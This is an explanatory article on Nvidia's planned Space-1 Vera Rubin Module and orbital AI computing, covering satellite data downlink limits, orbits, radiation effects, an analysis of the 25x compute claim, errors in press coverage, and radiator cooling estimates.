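# Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin Module and its March 2026 plan for computing in orbit

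## Why put AI computers on satellites

The Space-1 Vera Rubin Module is a planned AI computer for satellites. Nvidia, an American chip designer, announced it on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its yearly conference in San Jose, but gave no release date. The announcement also covered two smaller computers, IGX Thor and Jetson Orin, which customers could already buy.

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor that does many calculations in parallel. GPUs were first made to draw video games, but since 2006 Nvidia's CUDA software has let programmers use them for other work. Modern AI consists mostly of this kind of parallel arithmetic. Developers first train a model by adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data, then run it to get answers. Nvidia intended the Space-1 module for this second step, called inference. According to a December 2026 technical post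 (Nvidia, 2026), the company's products have been used in orbit since 2018. They include the small Jetson computers and Hopper, a generation of data-center GPUs.

Nvidia's March press release (2026) grouped together two uses of computing in orbit. In onboard processing, a satellite analyzes data from its own camera, radar or radio receiver before sending results to Earth. An orbital data center is one or more satellites whose main job is to run computing work for customers. Much of that work would come from the ground, and the satellites would run it on solar power.

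Onboard processing makes sense because the data is already in space and is hard to send down. That reasoning doesn't justify using orbital data centers for requests from the ground. A question typed in Chicago starts on Earth and the answer has to return there, so sending it through orbit is worthwhile only if power is cheaper or easier to get in space. The two ideas are easy to confuse because they are often described in the same terms. Nvidia's product page *Space Computing*, for example, defines orbital data centers as running AI "in space instead of sending raw data to Earth", which describes onboard processing. Some designs do combine the two. In *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose large computing satellites that would receive and analyze images from neighboring satellites.

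### Data that is already in orbit

Most satellites that photograph the planet fly in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground. *Trabant* (Pfandzelter, Perdrizet and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 95% of the more than 1,200 Earth-observation satellites. A low orbit gives sharper pictures and costs less to reach, but a satellite there moves at more than 25,000 km/h and circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half, so any one ground station has it in view for only a few minutes at a time. The downlink, the radio or laser connection that carries data from satellite to ground, works only during those minutes unless there is a relay satellite.

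Pelican, an imaging satellite from the American company Planet, has enough published figures for a rough sum. Planet gives the first-generation camera a resolution of 50 cm and a swath (the width of the strip it photographs) of 8 km. One lap covers about 40,000 km of ground in about 95 minutes, so the strip can grow by 7 km every second. Each square meter holds four pixels. Assume two bytes per pixel, and the sharpest of the camera's seven color bands alone produces

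$$7{,}000\ \text{m/s} \times 8{,}000\ \text{m} \times 4\ \text{pixels/m}^2 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 0.45\ \text{GB/s}.$$

Half of each orbit is in darkness and most of the rest is over ocean, which leaves about three and a half hours a day over sunlit land. Photographing all of that land would yield about 5.6 terabytes (TB). After launching the first Pelican in November 2023, Planet said it expected each satellite to send down 1 to 2 TB a day through a radio with a planned peak rate of 10 gigabits per second. That would cover roughly a fifth to a third of the land images in only one of seven bands. Sending that much data would take just 13 to 27 minutes at full speed, so time in view of a ground station limits the total at least as much as the radio does.

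This figure is an upper limit, because Pelican turns to photograph chosen places rather than a continuous strip, and compression would shrink the files. However, Planet plans 30 cm pixels for the next generation, which would nearly triple the data from each square meter.

Cheaper satellites can send much less data. *Resource-efficient In-orbit Detection of Earth Objects* (2024) gives the example of a six-minute contact at 100 megabits per second, which carries at most 4.39 GB, or about ten seconds of output from Pelican's camera at the rate above. Pfandzelter and colleagues calculate that even a camera with coarse 10-meter pixels collects about 3 GB per orbit along a strip less than 3 km wide. A typical satellite can send between a few hundred megabytes and a few gigabytes per pass. The extreme case is SpIRIT, a small research satellite whose imaging computer is limited to sending 1 megabyte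 a day. According to *Mitigating Challenges of the Space Environment for Onboard Artificial Intelligence* (2024), one uncompressed picture is 28 times that daily limit, so it would take four weeks to send.

Processing images on the satellite reduces the amount of data it has to send to the ground. In the simplest version, a model detects clouds so that the satellite can discard images that show nothing else. The European Space Agency's Φ-Sat-1 mission demonstrated this kind of cloud detection. A more ambitious version sends alerts instead of images. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) contrasts gigabytes of raw images with kilobytes of alerts, and delays of hours or days with fractions of a second. The comparison of delays overstates the gain in speed, because a model may spot an aircraft in a fraction of a second, but the alert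 must still wait for a ground station or a relay satellite. Nvidia makes the more modest claim of cutting the delay from hours to minutes.

Better radios and more ground stations also relieve the bottleneck, and Planet has used both extensively. Its older Dove satellites together sent down 30 TB a day in 2022, according to Planet's Kiruthika Devaraj, writing for the internet registry APNIC (2022). At 1 to 2 TB a day each, 15 to 30 Pelicans would match that fleet. A customer who wants a crop map by the end of the week may therefore have little use for a GPU in orbit. A fire service needs results sooner, and the gaps between a satellite's contacts with the ground delay them. In a case study, *OrbitChain* (2025), a design for sharing image analysis among satellites, reports measurements of those gaps that rule out real-time analysis on the ground. It also found that even after satellites discard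 poor images, they hold more valuable data than the ground can receive and analyze in time.

Deleting data in orbit also has a drawback, because nobody can later use the discarded pixels to answer a new question. Nvidia expected much of the data to keep flowing into archives on Earth, and its March announcement included a server GPU for searching them.

### Work that comes up from the ground

The case for orbital data centers rests on sunlight. A solar panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at mid-latitude on the ground, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the Google paper behind the Project Suncatcher research effort. Panels on the ground receive less because of night, weather and the atmosphere. Engineers have proposed solar power stations in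 space for decades, but getting the electricity down to Earth has always been a major obstacle. Google proposes to avoid this problem by using the electricity in orbit to power computers there.

An ordinary low orbit is a poor place for AI computers. The satellite passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit, for up to about 35 minutes (Cooper and Nikas, 2026, *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*), and batteries must supply all its power during that time. Over five years, the satellite cools and warms roughly 25,000 times, which ages its batteries and solder joints.

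Designers of orbital data centers mostly choose a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. The satellite is always above places where the Sun is rising or setting, and the plane of its orbit faces the Sun. To keep facing the Sun as Earth travels around it, the plane must turn once a year. Earth's equatorial bulge can turn it without the satellite burning fuel, because the extra mass around the equator pulls on a tilted orbit and slowly swivels its plane around the planet's axis. The rate depends on the orbit's height and tilt. At 550 km, a tilt of 97.6 degrees gives the required rate of 0.9856 degrees a day.

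The sunlight is still not quite continuous. The orbit keeps pace with the Sun's average position, but the tilt of Earth's axis carries the Sun up to 23 degrees north or south of that position over the year. In a low orbit, this is enough to put part of each lap in shadow for a season. For the 650 km orbit in Google's paper, Cooper and Nikas calculate 96.2% sunlight, with eclipses on 87 days of the year, none longer than 20 minutes. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) assumes a 1,000 km orbit with no eclipses, but Cooper and Nikas find 130 hours of darkness a year at that altitude. The shadow season disappears only above about 1,400 km. Below that, an orbital data center needs either batteries or customers who can tolerate interruptions.

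Much computing would not be worth moving to orbit. Sun and colleagues favor tasks with small inputs and heavy computation. A request to a language model often fits this well, since a few kilobytes of text can require a great deal of arithmetic and the answer is only a few kilobytes more. Work that keeps consulting a large database on the ground fits badly. So does training a big model from scratch on data stored on Earth, because the data would exceed what the uplink can practically carry. Operators also give up what a building on the ground provides. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists grid power, active cooling, dense networks and human maintenance. No technician can replace a failed GPU in orbit, and Google's paper includes repair there among the problems still to solve.

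### What a satellite can carry and survive

Engineers shorten the limits of size, weight and power to "SWaP". Weight adds to the cost of launch, for which Pfandzelter and colleagues use a figure of about $2,500 per kilogram on a shared commercial rocket. Power is usually the tightest limit. The smallest imaging satellites, made of a few 10 cm cubes joined together, generate 10 to 30 watts. The platform for Planet's Pelican has a 600-watt power system, which must run the radio, camera and steering as well as any computer. One Rubin GPU, the type on the Space-1 module, draws about 1,800 watts in its data-center form, according to Gaalema and colleagues. That is three times Pelican's entire supply and would require about five square meters of the solar cells they assume. A chip of this class therefore needs a satellite designed around it, while a Jetson can be added to a satellite built for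 another purpose.

All that electricity ends up as heat. There is no air or water around the spacecraft to carry the heat away, so it can leave only as infrared light radiated from the spacecraft's surfaces.

Radiation in the other sense, fast particles from the Sun and deep space, harms chips in two ways. One is through the total ionizing dose, the amount of radiation a chip absorbs over its life. Passing particles leave electric charge in the chip's insulating layers, and this charge builds up over months and years, degrading the chip until it fails. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate a dose of about 150 rad a year (the rad is a unit of absorbed dose) for the Suncatcher orbit behind shielding equal to 10 mm of aluminum, or about 750 rad over a five-year mission.

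A single-event upset happens in an instant, when one energetic particle crosses a chip and leaves a dense trail of charge that flips a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1. The chip itself is usually undamaged. The computer may freeze until something restarts it, which designers can plan for, but a wrong number that nobody notices is worse. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, but it can miss errors in a processor's logic. An undetected error during inference may spoil one answer, but during training, later calculations build on the bad number, and Google's researchers are particularly worried about undetected flips there.

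### The setting in early 2026

Nvidia made its announcement a few months after some very large companies had taken up the idea. Google's Suncatcher paper, published in November 2025, outlined a cluster of 81 satellites, 2 km across, carrying Google's own AI chips. Google planned to launch two prototypes in 2027. In January 2026, the rocket company SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. On 2 February it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm, in a deal that reportedly valued the two companies at $1.25 trillion (Fortune, 2026). xAI was also one of Nvidia's largest customers, as Gülen noted in *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin Space-1 for orbital data centers* (2026). Musk gave electricity as the reason for moving to orbit. In a statement quoted by GovConWire, he said that AI's demand for it "simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions" without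 hardship for communities and the environment. Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) support the claim that power supplies are strained more than the claim that demand can't be met on the ground. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) puts data-center electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and about 950 in 2030, and reports that slow grid connections and a shortage of gas turbines are delaying projects. Yet the 2030 figure is only around 3% of the world's electricity. The delays could still be reason enough for a company to put its chips in orbit, provided that it can do so before it could get power on the ground.

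## What Nvidia announced on 16 March 2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, spent 43 seconds on space during a GTC keynote that lasted two hours and 19 minutes. He discussed it between DSX, Nvidia's software for designing data centers on the ground, and OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. According to Nvidia's transcript of the keynote (2026), Huang first promised to "spend very little time on this". He then said "we're going to space" and added that Nvidia was already there: "Thor is radiation approved and we're in satellites." Thor is a family of small computers that includes IGX Thor. Huang didn't say who had approved it or how much radiation it could take.

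He turned next to data centers in orbit, which he called "obviously very complicated to do". The module was a new computer that Nvidia was working on with its partners, and it would go to space and "start data centers" there. Cooling was still an open problem. Huang noted that in space there is "just radiation" to carry heat away and said Nvidia had yet to figure out how to cool the systems, though it had "lots of great engineers working on it". (In the transcript he says that space has "no connection". SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, heard "no conduction", which is surely right.)

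Nvidia's press release from the same day, headlined "NVIDIA Launches Space Computing, Rocketing AI Into Orbit", describes something much closer to a finished product. The company wrote that the module "delivers data-center-class AI at scale" and lets large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, run in space. The release mentions cooling only once, where the head of Sophia Space, a partner company, describes his own firm's computers.

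Nvidia mentioned only near the end of the release that the module would become available "at a later date". In the legal notice below that, it said that many of its products were still "in various stages", that it would offer them on a "when-and-if-available basis" and that it accepted no liability for delays. Technology companies routinely include such notices. A customer who read only the release would not have learned that cooling was unsolved. The release doesn't strictly contradict the keynote, since engineers can know how fast a chip is before they know how to cool it in orbit.

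### Four products, three of them on sale

Nvidia designed the Space-1 module mainly for orbital data centers and for satellites that must analyze large streams of data from their own instruments in real time. It combines a GPU from Rubin, the company's 2026 generation of data-center chips, with a CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software. A fast link connects the chips.

Customers could already buy the other three products. IGX Thor is for machines whose failure would be dangerous or expensive. It has functional safety features, which limit the harm a fault can do, and secure boot, which stops the computer from starting software that someone has tampered with. Nvidia recommended Jetson Orin, the smallest of the group, for processing camera, navigation and sensor data on satellites and on the vehicles that service them.

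The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition is a GPU for servers on the ground. Nvidia claimed that it analyzes large image archives up to 100 times faster than "legacy CPU-based batch systems". The release doesn't identify those systems or the task, so nobody outside the company can check the figure.

Nvidia described its space hardware as engineered for places where size, weight and power are limited, but it didn't publish the module's mass or power consumption, which a satellite designer needs from the start. It also gave no price, launch date or radiation rating, and the release doesn't mention radiation. Huang's remark about approval concerned Thor, so a designer can't use it to judge how a Rubin GPU would perform under radiation.

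The number of GPUs on the module is unclear. Nvidia's specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a data-center rack that links 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs to work as one computer, show the chips grouped into "superchips" of two GPUs and one CPU. The press release refers to "the Rubin GPU on the module", which suggests there is only one. But Nvidia's space product page later promised up to 25 times more AI compute "per GPU", which could mean there are more. A second GPU would roughly double the module's power and cooling needs.

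Some journalists filled such gaps with details of the data-center hardware. Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) lists six chips for the module, including an Ethernet switch, but those are the chips of the whole Vera Rubin platform. Nvidia's release mentions only the CPU, the GPU and the link. The article also calls the module "space-qualified", though the release does not claim that it has passed qualification tests.

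### Where the factor of 25 comes from

The most specific claim in the release is that the module's Rubin GPU delivers "up to 25x more AI compute" for inference in space than an H100, a data-center GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. "AI compute" is not a standard measure, and Nvidia didn't publish its calculation, but the peak speeds it lists for the data-center versions of the two chips give the same ratio.

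Nvidia gives these speeds in petaflops. One petaflop is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) arithmetic operations per second on numbers that can have a fractional part. For inference with NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format, the listed peak of a Rubin GPU is 50 petaflops. The H100 is fastest with 8-bit numbers, for which Nvidia's H100 product page shows 3.958 petaflops and an asterisk. A footnote in the H100 datasheet explains that the starred figures assume "sparsity", a way of skipping some of the arithmetic, and that the speed without it is half as high, or 1.979 petaflops. Dividing the Rubin figure by this lower one gives

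$$\frac{50}{1.979} \approx 25.3.$$

Nvidia (2022) introduced the H100 with a preliminary estimate of 2 petaflops for the same speed, which would make the ratio exactly 25. This is almost certainly how Nvidia arrived at its claim. Besides the improvement in the chip, the ratio reflects Rubin's smaller number format and a speedup from sparsity that is counted only for Rubin.

An AI model consists largely of stored numbers, called weights, which the chip multiplies by the data passing through the model. A weight stored in 8 bits can have 256 different patterns, while one stored in 4 bits can have only 16, so it is much less precise. But shorter numbers need smaller multiplication circuits and give the chip less data to move, so it can do more multiplications per second. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the H100's peak speed, and going from 8 bits to 4 doubles Rubin's, from 17.5 to 35 petaflops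 without sparsity. Comparing 4-bit Rubin with the 8-bit H100 therefore includes a factor of two that comes from using less precise numbers.

That factor is a real benefit if the model still gives good answers. NVFP4 limits the loss of accuracy by giving each small group of numbers a shared scale factor, so the same 16 patterns can represent tiny values in one group and large values in another. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports accuracy on par with longer formats. It also shows that real speed can fall well short of peak speed. On Blackwell Ultra, the generation before Rubin, the 4-bit peak is three times the 8-bit peak, but when Nvidia used 512 of these GPUs to train a language model with 405 billion weights, the 4-bit run was 1.9 times as fast as an earlier 8-bit one. The ratio could differ for inference.

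Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, because the result is always zero. In the "2:4" pattern that Nvidia's chips use, at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, which doubles the H100's listed peak and raises Rubin's 4-bit peak from 35 to 50 petaflops. Nvidia's specifications label the 50 petaflops as a "sparse specification", but the press release has no such note.

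Nvidia has a case for treating the two chips differently. To use sparsity on an H100, developers normally have to set half of a model's weights to zero in advance, then retrain it to recover accuracy, and few do. Rubin can detect numbers to skip while the model is running. Nvidia claims that most models need no changes to benefit, according to ServeTheHome's (2026) report from the Hot Chips conference.

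Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* describes how this can work in attention, the step in which a language model scores how relevant each earlier piece of text is to the current one. The GPU calculates all the scores, then compresses them to the 2:4 pattern, so the following steps have about half as many numbers to process. The first calculation still runs in full, so even attention does not run at the sparse speed throughout.

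The size of Rubin's advantage depends heavily on which speeds go into the division:

| Comparison | Rubin, petaflops | H100, petaflops | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4-bit with sparsity against 8-bit without | 50 | 1.98 | 25.3 |
| 4-bit against 8-bit, both without sparsity | 35 | 1.98 | 17.7 |
| 4-bit against 8-bit, both with sparsity | 50 | 3.96 | 12.6 |
| Both 8-bit, without sparsity | 17.5 | 1.98 | 8.8 |
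| Both 16-bit, without sparsity | 4 | 0.99 | 4.0 |

The fairest of these ratios is 8.8 for a developer who wants to run an existing 8-bit model unchanged, and 17.7 for one who can convert the model to NVFP4. With NVFP4, the ratio could exceed 17.7 if Rubin's sparsity works as well as Nvidia claims.

Memory speed, rather than peak arithmetic, is sometimes what limits a GPU. When a language model writes its answer, the GPU has to read weights from memory for each token (a short piece of text), and Nvidia's engineers describe this stage as limited by memory. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second. For Rubin, Nvidia lists 19.2 in one place and up to 22 in another, which is 5.7 to 6.6 times as much. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the amount to read and could raise the gain to between 11 and 13 times. But an H100 can also store weights in 4 bits and expand them before doing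 the arithmetic, which would remove most of that extra gain. Rubin also has 288 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, so a single GPU can hold a much bigger model.

The gain per watt is also smaller than 25-fold. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If a Rubin GPU draws 1,800 watts, the figure Gaalema and colleagues give, it needs about 2.6 times as much power, so the 25-fold increase in speed becomes roughly a tenfold increase per watt. With 8-bit numbers on both chips, the increase per watt is about 3.4-fold. These are still large improvements for a satellite with a fixed power supply.

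Using the H100 as the baseline also makes the number bigger. Nvidia says Rubin's peak performance for 4-bit inference is five times that of Blackwell, the generation between the two. The H100 was a reasonable reference in March 2026 because the startup Starcloud had put one in orbit a few months earlier, but a company planning a new satellite would not have been choosing between Rubin and the H100, which dates from 2022.

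These speeds are for chips in data centers, where Vera Rubin racks have liquid cooling and steady power. Nvidia has published no separate measurements for the module. If a satellite can't supply full power or get rid of the heat, its operator will have to run the GPU more slowly.

### Which products the partners named

Nvidia announced that six companies "are using NVIDIA accelerated computing platforms" for space missions "across orbital and ground environments". This wording could include a company that uses Nvidia's chips only to process satellite images on Earth. Five of the six companies supplied quotations from their chief executives, which give more detail about the hardware each had in mind.

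| Company | Nvidia product in its quotation | What the company wanted to do |
|---|---|---|
| Aetherflux | Space-1 module | Run AI in orbit on solar power |
| Kepler Communications | Jetson Orin | Manage and route data across its satellite network |
| Sophia Space | Jetson Orin | Add AI to computers in orbit that customers can use |
| Planet | CorrDiff AI models | Turn images into useful information in near real time |
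| Starcloud | None | Train and run AI models in orbital data centers |
| Axiom Space | No quotation | Not stated |

Aetherflux was the only company to name the module. Its founder, Baiju Bhatt, wrote that the module "delivers high-performance, energy-efficient AI at the edge in orbit", although no module was in orbit. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) more accurately reported that Aetherflux planned to work with Nvidia and use the module in future satellites.

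CorrDiff is Nvidia software for adding fine detail to coarse weather data, so Planet's quotation doesn't show what hardware the company would fly. Planet gave more detail in its own announcement that day. ISS Tracker's *Nvidia unveils AI computing module for space-based data centers* reported that Planet had tested a Thor computer for use in space and planned to put it on its next generation of imaging satellites. Philip Johnston of Starcloud spoke only of bringing "true hyperscale-class AI computing to orbit" with Nvidia, meaning the kind of computing that the largest cloud companies offer.

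Most of the named hardware was therefore for the kind of small computers that satellites already carried. In Network World's *Nvidia joins push for data centers in space* (2026), Chen Su, Nvidia's head of edge AI product marketing, called Jetson Orin the most popular GPU for use in space. Asked about an analyst's criticism of orbital data centers, he said customers were currently using Nvidia's chips for "edge computing workloads", which means processing data close to where a sensor collects it. Kepler, for example, already had 40 Jetson Orin modules on ten satellites.

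### Mistakes in the coverage

Several news reports made the module sound further along than it was. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) introduced the module and immediately afterwards said that six companies were "understood to have already deployed the platform". No company had deployed the module. The article's own subheading was "No release date yet", and further down it correctly described the six as users of Nvidia's platforms in general. The writer had probably mistaken Nvidia's statement about all its products for one about the module. Payload's *Nvidia Unveils New Hardware to Unlock Orbital Data Centers* avoided this mistake and said that the module "isn't yet commercially available".

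Other journalists thought the module contained the two smaller computers. Shein (2026) wrote in *Nvidia Launches Space-Ready AI Platforms for Orbital Data Centers* that it "includes the IGX Thor and Jetson Orin platforms", and ISS Tracker's article has a similar sentence. Nvidia's product page lists all three as separate products. Their GPUs also come from different generations, with Jetson Orin using the Ampere design, IGX Thor using Blackwell and the module using Rubin. The confusion may have started with the press release's summary, where Nvidia named all three in one sentence. This mistake could lead readers to conclude that parts of the module were already on sale, or that Huang's comment about radiation approval applied to it.

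*Nvidia Making AI Module For Outer Space*, a story from the news agency AFP published by Deccan Chronicle, reported that Starcloud was planning a satellite launch in November that would be the "cosmic debut" of the new module. The phrase comes from *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space*, an earlier Nvidia post about Starcloud-1, the satellite that carried the H100. In that post, Nvidia wrote that a launch planned for November would mark the H100's "cosmic debut". AFP's story shares other details with the post, including a satellite the size of a small refrigerator, a hundredfold increase in computing power and Johnston's prediction about where companies will build data centers in ten years.

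The launch that AFP described as still to come had taken place on 2 November 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Starcloud also says that Starcloud-1 launched that month and that its chip is an H100. AFP had mentioned the flight earlier in the same story, as something Starcloud did "late last year", without noticing that both passages were about the same satellite.

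Reports also differed on when the module would be available. Mobility Engineering Technology wrote that Nvidia expected it "later this year", meaning 2026, but gave no source, and the press release contains no such date. Su told Network World that it would be available in 2027. His answer is the better evidence because it came from a named Nvidia manager responsible for marketing this kind of product. By December 2026, Nvidia had removed the module from its product page and was instead promoting Kyber Galaxy, the larger orbital system it had announced with SpaceX.

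## Cooling a Vera Rubin module by radiation alone

Nvidia hasn't described a radiator (a heat-emitting panel) for the Space-1 module, but the size it would need can be estimated because physicists worked out in the 19th century how much heat a warm surface gives off in a vacuum. Huang left the cooling problem open in his keynote, and the harder part is moving heat from a few square centimeters of silicon to several square meters of panel without overheating the chip or making the satellite too heavy.

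### From the chip to the panel

Heat flows only from a hotter object to a cooler one, so the temperature must drop at every step from the chip, the hottest part of the chain, to the radiator's surface, the coolest.

On the Vera Rubin board that Nvidia sells for data centers on the ground, heat passes from the transistors through the silicon into a metal lid, which spreads it sideways. A thin layer of liquid metal carries it from the lid into a cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through narrow channels. Chu, Patel and Nishball's *Vera Rubin* (2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia reduced the spacing of these channels from 150 to 100 micrometers. The closer spacing puts more metal in contact with the coolant, so the heat can cross with a smaller drop in temperature. Nvidia specifies coolant that enters at 45 °C, and Gaalema and colleagues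 estimate that the transistors then run at 85 to 90 °C, which still leaves a drop of 40 to 45 °C between the transistors and the incoming coolant.

The coolant warms as it passes the chips, then carries the heat to the radiator. The less the designer allows it to warm, the faster it must flow. Removing 6 kW with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 0.14 kg of water per second, or nearly 9 liters a minute. Allowing only 5 degrees would keep the chips cooler but double the flow. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, notes that the pump's power can rise faster than the flow, because pushing liquid faster also takes more pressure. The pump's electricity also becomes heat, adding to the radiator's load.

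At the radiator, the heat passes through the coolant tube walls and spreads along thin fins. The far edge of a fin is cooler than the tube, so it radiates less heat.

Heat pipes and vapor chambers can replace the pump over short distances. Both are sealed metal containers with a little liquid inside. The liquid boils where the chip heats it, and the vapor moves to the cooler parts and condenses there, releasing the heat. A fine mesh called a wick then draws the liquid back, as a paper towel soaks up water. Gaalema and colleagues say a flat vapor chamber can carry heat up to about one meter. They estimate a temperature drop of only 5 to 7 degrees from transistor to radiator, but this assumes a design that gives each kilowatt of computing its own large panel.

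A data center on the ground has the same cold plates and coolant, but it can pass the heat to outdoor air through a cooling tower. Vera Rubin is easier to adapt than the Blackwell generation in one respect, because liquid cools the whole board. According to Chu and colleagues, Blackwell boards relied on air for about 15% of their cooling, and fans are useless in a vacuum.

### How much area a kilowatt needs

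The amount of heat a radiator can shed follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, with a term subtracted for the heat it absorbs:

$$Q = A\,(\varepsilon \sigma T^4 - q)$$

Here $Q$ is the net heat leaving the radiator in watts, and $A$ is the area of its emitting surface in square meters. The emissivity $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, is the surface's emission as a fraction of a perfect emitter's at the same temperature. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant $\sigma$ is $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. $T$ is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and $q$ is the power in watts that each square meter absorbs from sunlight and Earth's infrared.

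Take a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 at 350 K, or 77 °C. Each face emits

$$0.9 \times 5.67 \times 10^{-8} \times 350^4 \approx 766\ \text{W/m}^2,$$

so a panel that emits from one side needs 1.31 m² to shed a kilowatt. A panel that emits from both sides needs half as much.

The panel must also radiate away any heat it absorbs, so it has to be larger. Direct sunlight brings 1,361 W to each square meter that faces it. Even a white coating that absorbed a fifth of this would take in about 270 W per square meter, over a third of what the panel emits at 350 K. Designers therefore turn radiators edge-on to the Sun or put them in the shade of the solar panels.

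Earth is harder to avoid, because it fills much of the view from a low orbit. It reflects sunlight and emits infrared. A coating can reflect most sunlight and still emit infrared well, but it can't also reflect most of Earth's infrared, because a surface that emits well at those wavelengths also absorbs well. For a panel whose back faces away from the Sun, Gaalema and colleagues' figures imply that Earth's infrared adds 34 W/m² at an altitude of 600 km and 24 W/m² at 1,000 km. Warm parts of the satellite, especially the solar panels, can add more heat.

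Turyshev uses a total of 150 W/m² for a realistic design. The last two columns of this table subtract that total and assume that both faces of a two-sided panel absorb the same amount.

| Surface temperature | Emitted per face, W/m² | One-sided, nothing absorbed, m²/kW | Two-sided, nothing absorbed, m²/kW | One-sided, 150 W/m² absorbed, m²/kW | Two-sided, 150 W/m² absorbed, m²/kW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
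| 300 K (27 °C) | 413 | 2.42 | 1.21 | 3.80 | 1.90 |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 605 | 1.65 | 0.83 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 766 | 1.31 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 0.81 |

The same absorbed heat adds 57% to the required radiator area at 300 K but only 24% at 350 K, because a hotter panel emits more heat per unit area.

Turyshev counts only 85% of the radiator's emission because other parts of the satellite block some of its view of space. At 350 K that leaves 651 W/m², or about 500 W/m² after subtracting the absorbed heat, so each kilowatt of heat needs 2.0 m² of emitting surface. He also assumes that pumps, radios, steering and power conversion use 25% as much electricity as the computers do. That electricity also becomes heat, which raises the area needed to 2.5 m² for each kilowatt of computing.

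### An estimate for the module

Nvidia hasn't given a power figure for the module, so the closest guide is the ground-based board of two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Vera Rubin Space-1 Module for orbital data centers* (2026) describes the module as based on this combination, although Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

Chu and colleagues put the board's power at about 4,800 W. At peak load, its two GPUs can each draw 2,300 W, which leaves 200 W for the CPU. This is the analysts' figure, not Nvidia's, but it is consistent with the cooling that server makers provide. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* plans for 227 kW per rack, or 6.3 kW for each of the rack's 36 boards, though that also has to cover the network switches and other equipment.

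At 2.5 m² per kilowatt, a 4.8 kW board would need about 12 m² of radiator. Turyshev's example assumes 5 kg per square meter, including the supports and some protection against punctures, so the radiator would weigh about 60 kg. These estimates are for a board designed for use on the ground, and the module could draw much less power.

The operator could also run the module at lower power. Gaalema and colleagues use a figure of 1,800 W per GPU, which is the lower of two standard settings according to Chu and colleagues, who report that the higher setting adds 20% to a rack's power but considerably less than 20% to its performance. The higher setting suits a satellite poorly, because every extra watt needs both solar panels and radiators. With the lower setting and 200 W for the CPU, the board would draw 3.8 kW and need about 9.5 m² of radiator. A module with only one GPU would draw about 2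 kW and need 5 m².

### Why the radiator can't simply run hotter

A radiator's emission rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a 10% increase from 350 to 385 K raises emission by 46%. At 400 K, the radiator would need only 59% of its area at 350 K to emit the same heat, ignoring any heat it absorbs.

The chip's temperature limit prevents designers from taking full advantage of this. Turyshev sets out the budget as a sum:

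$$T_{\text{chip}} = T_{\text{radiator}} + \Delta T_{\text{package}} + \Delta T_{\text{cold plate}} + \Delta T_{\text{loop}} + \Delta T_{\text{panel}}$$

Each $\Delta T$ is the temperature drop at one step: inside the chip's package, at the cold plate, along the coolant loop and within the radiator panel. For a given chip and cooling system, the total drop is roughly proportional to the heat flow. If the heat flow stays the same, raising the radiator's temperature by 10 degrees therefore makes the chip about 10 degrees hotter.

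Gaalema and colleagues put the limit for a Rubin GPU at 105 °C, above which it throttles, or slows down to produce less heat. They estimate that with the liquid cooling used on the ground, the coolant can be no hotter than 60 °C to keep the GPU within that limit. Turyshev's radiator is at 77 °C. If the coolant were at the same temperature and the chip were still 40 to 45 degrees hotter than the coolant, the chip would be at 117 to 122 °C.

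The estimate of 12 m² for the full-power board is therefore probably too low, unless Nvidia develops better cold plates for the module. If the radiator ran at 45 °C, the temperature of Nvidia's coolant on the ground, and Turyshev's other assumptions held, it would need an area of about 20 m² and have a mass of about 100 kg. At the lower power setting, an operator could run the radiator at 60 °C, and 12 m² would be enough. Both figures are simplified because they use one temperature for the panel and the coolant. In practice, the coolant enters the radiator somewhat hotter than it leaves, and the panel's surface is cooler than the liquid inside.

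Another option is to keep the radiator at 77 °C and give the GPU less power. That leaves 28 degrees for all the temperature drops between the GPU and the radiator, enough for roughly 1,100 to 1,300 W per GPU.

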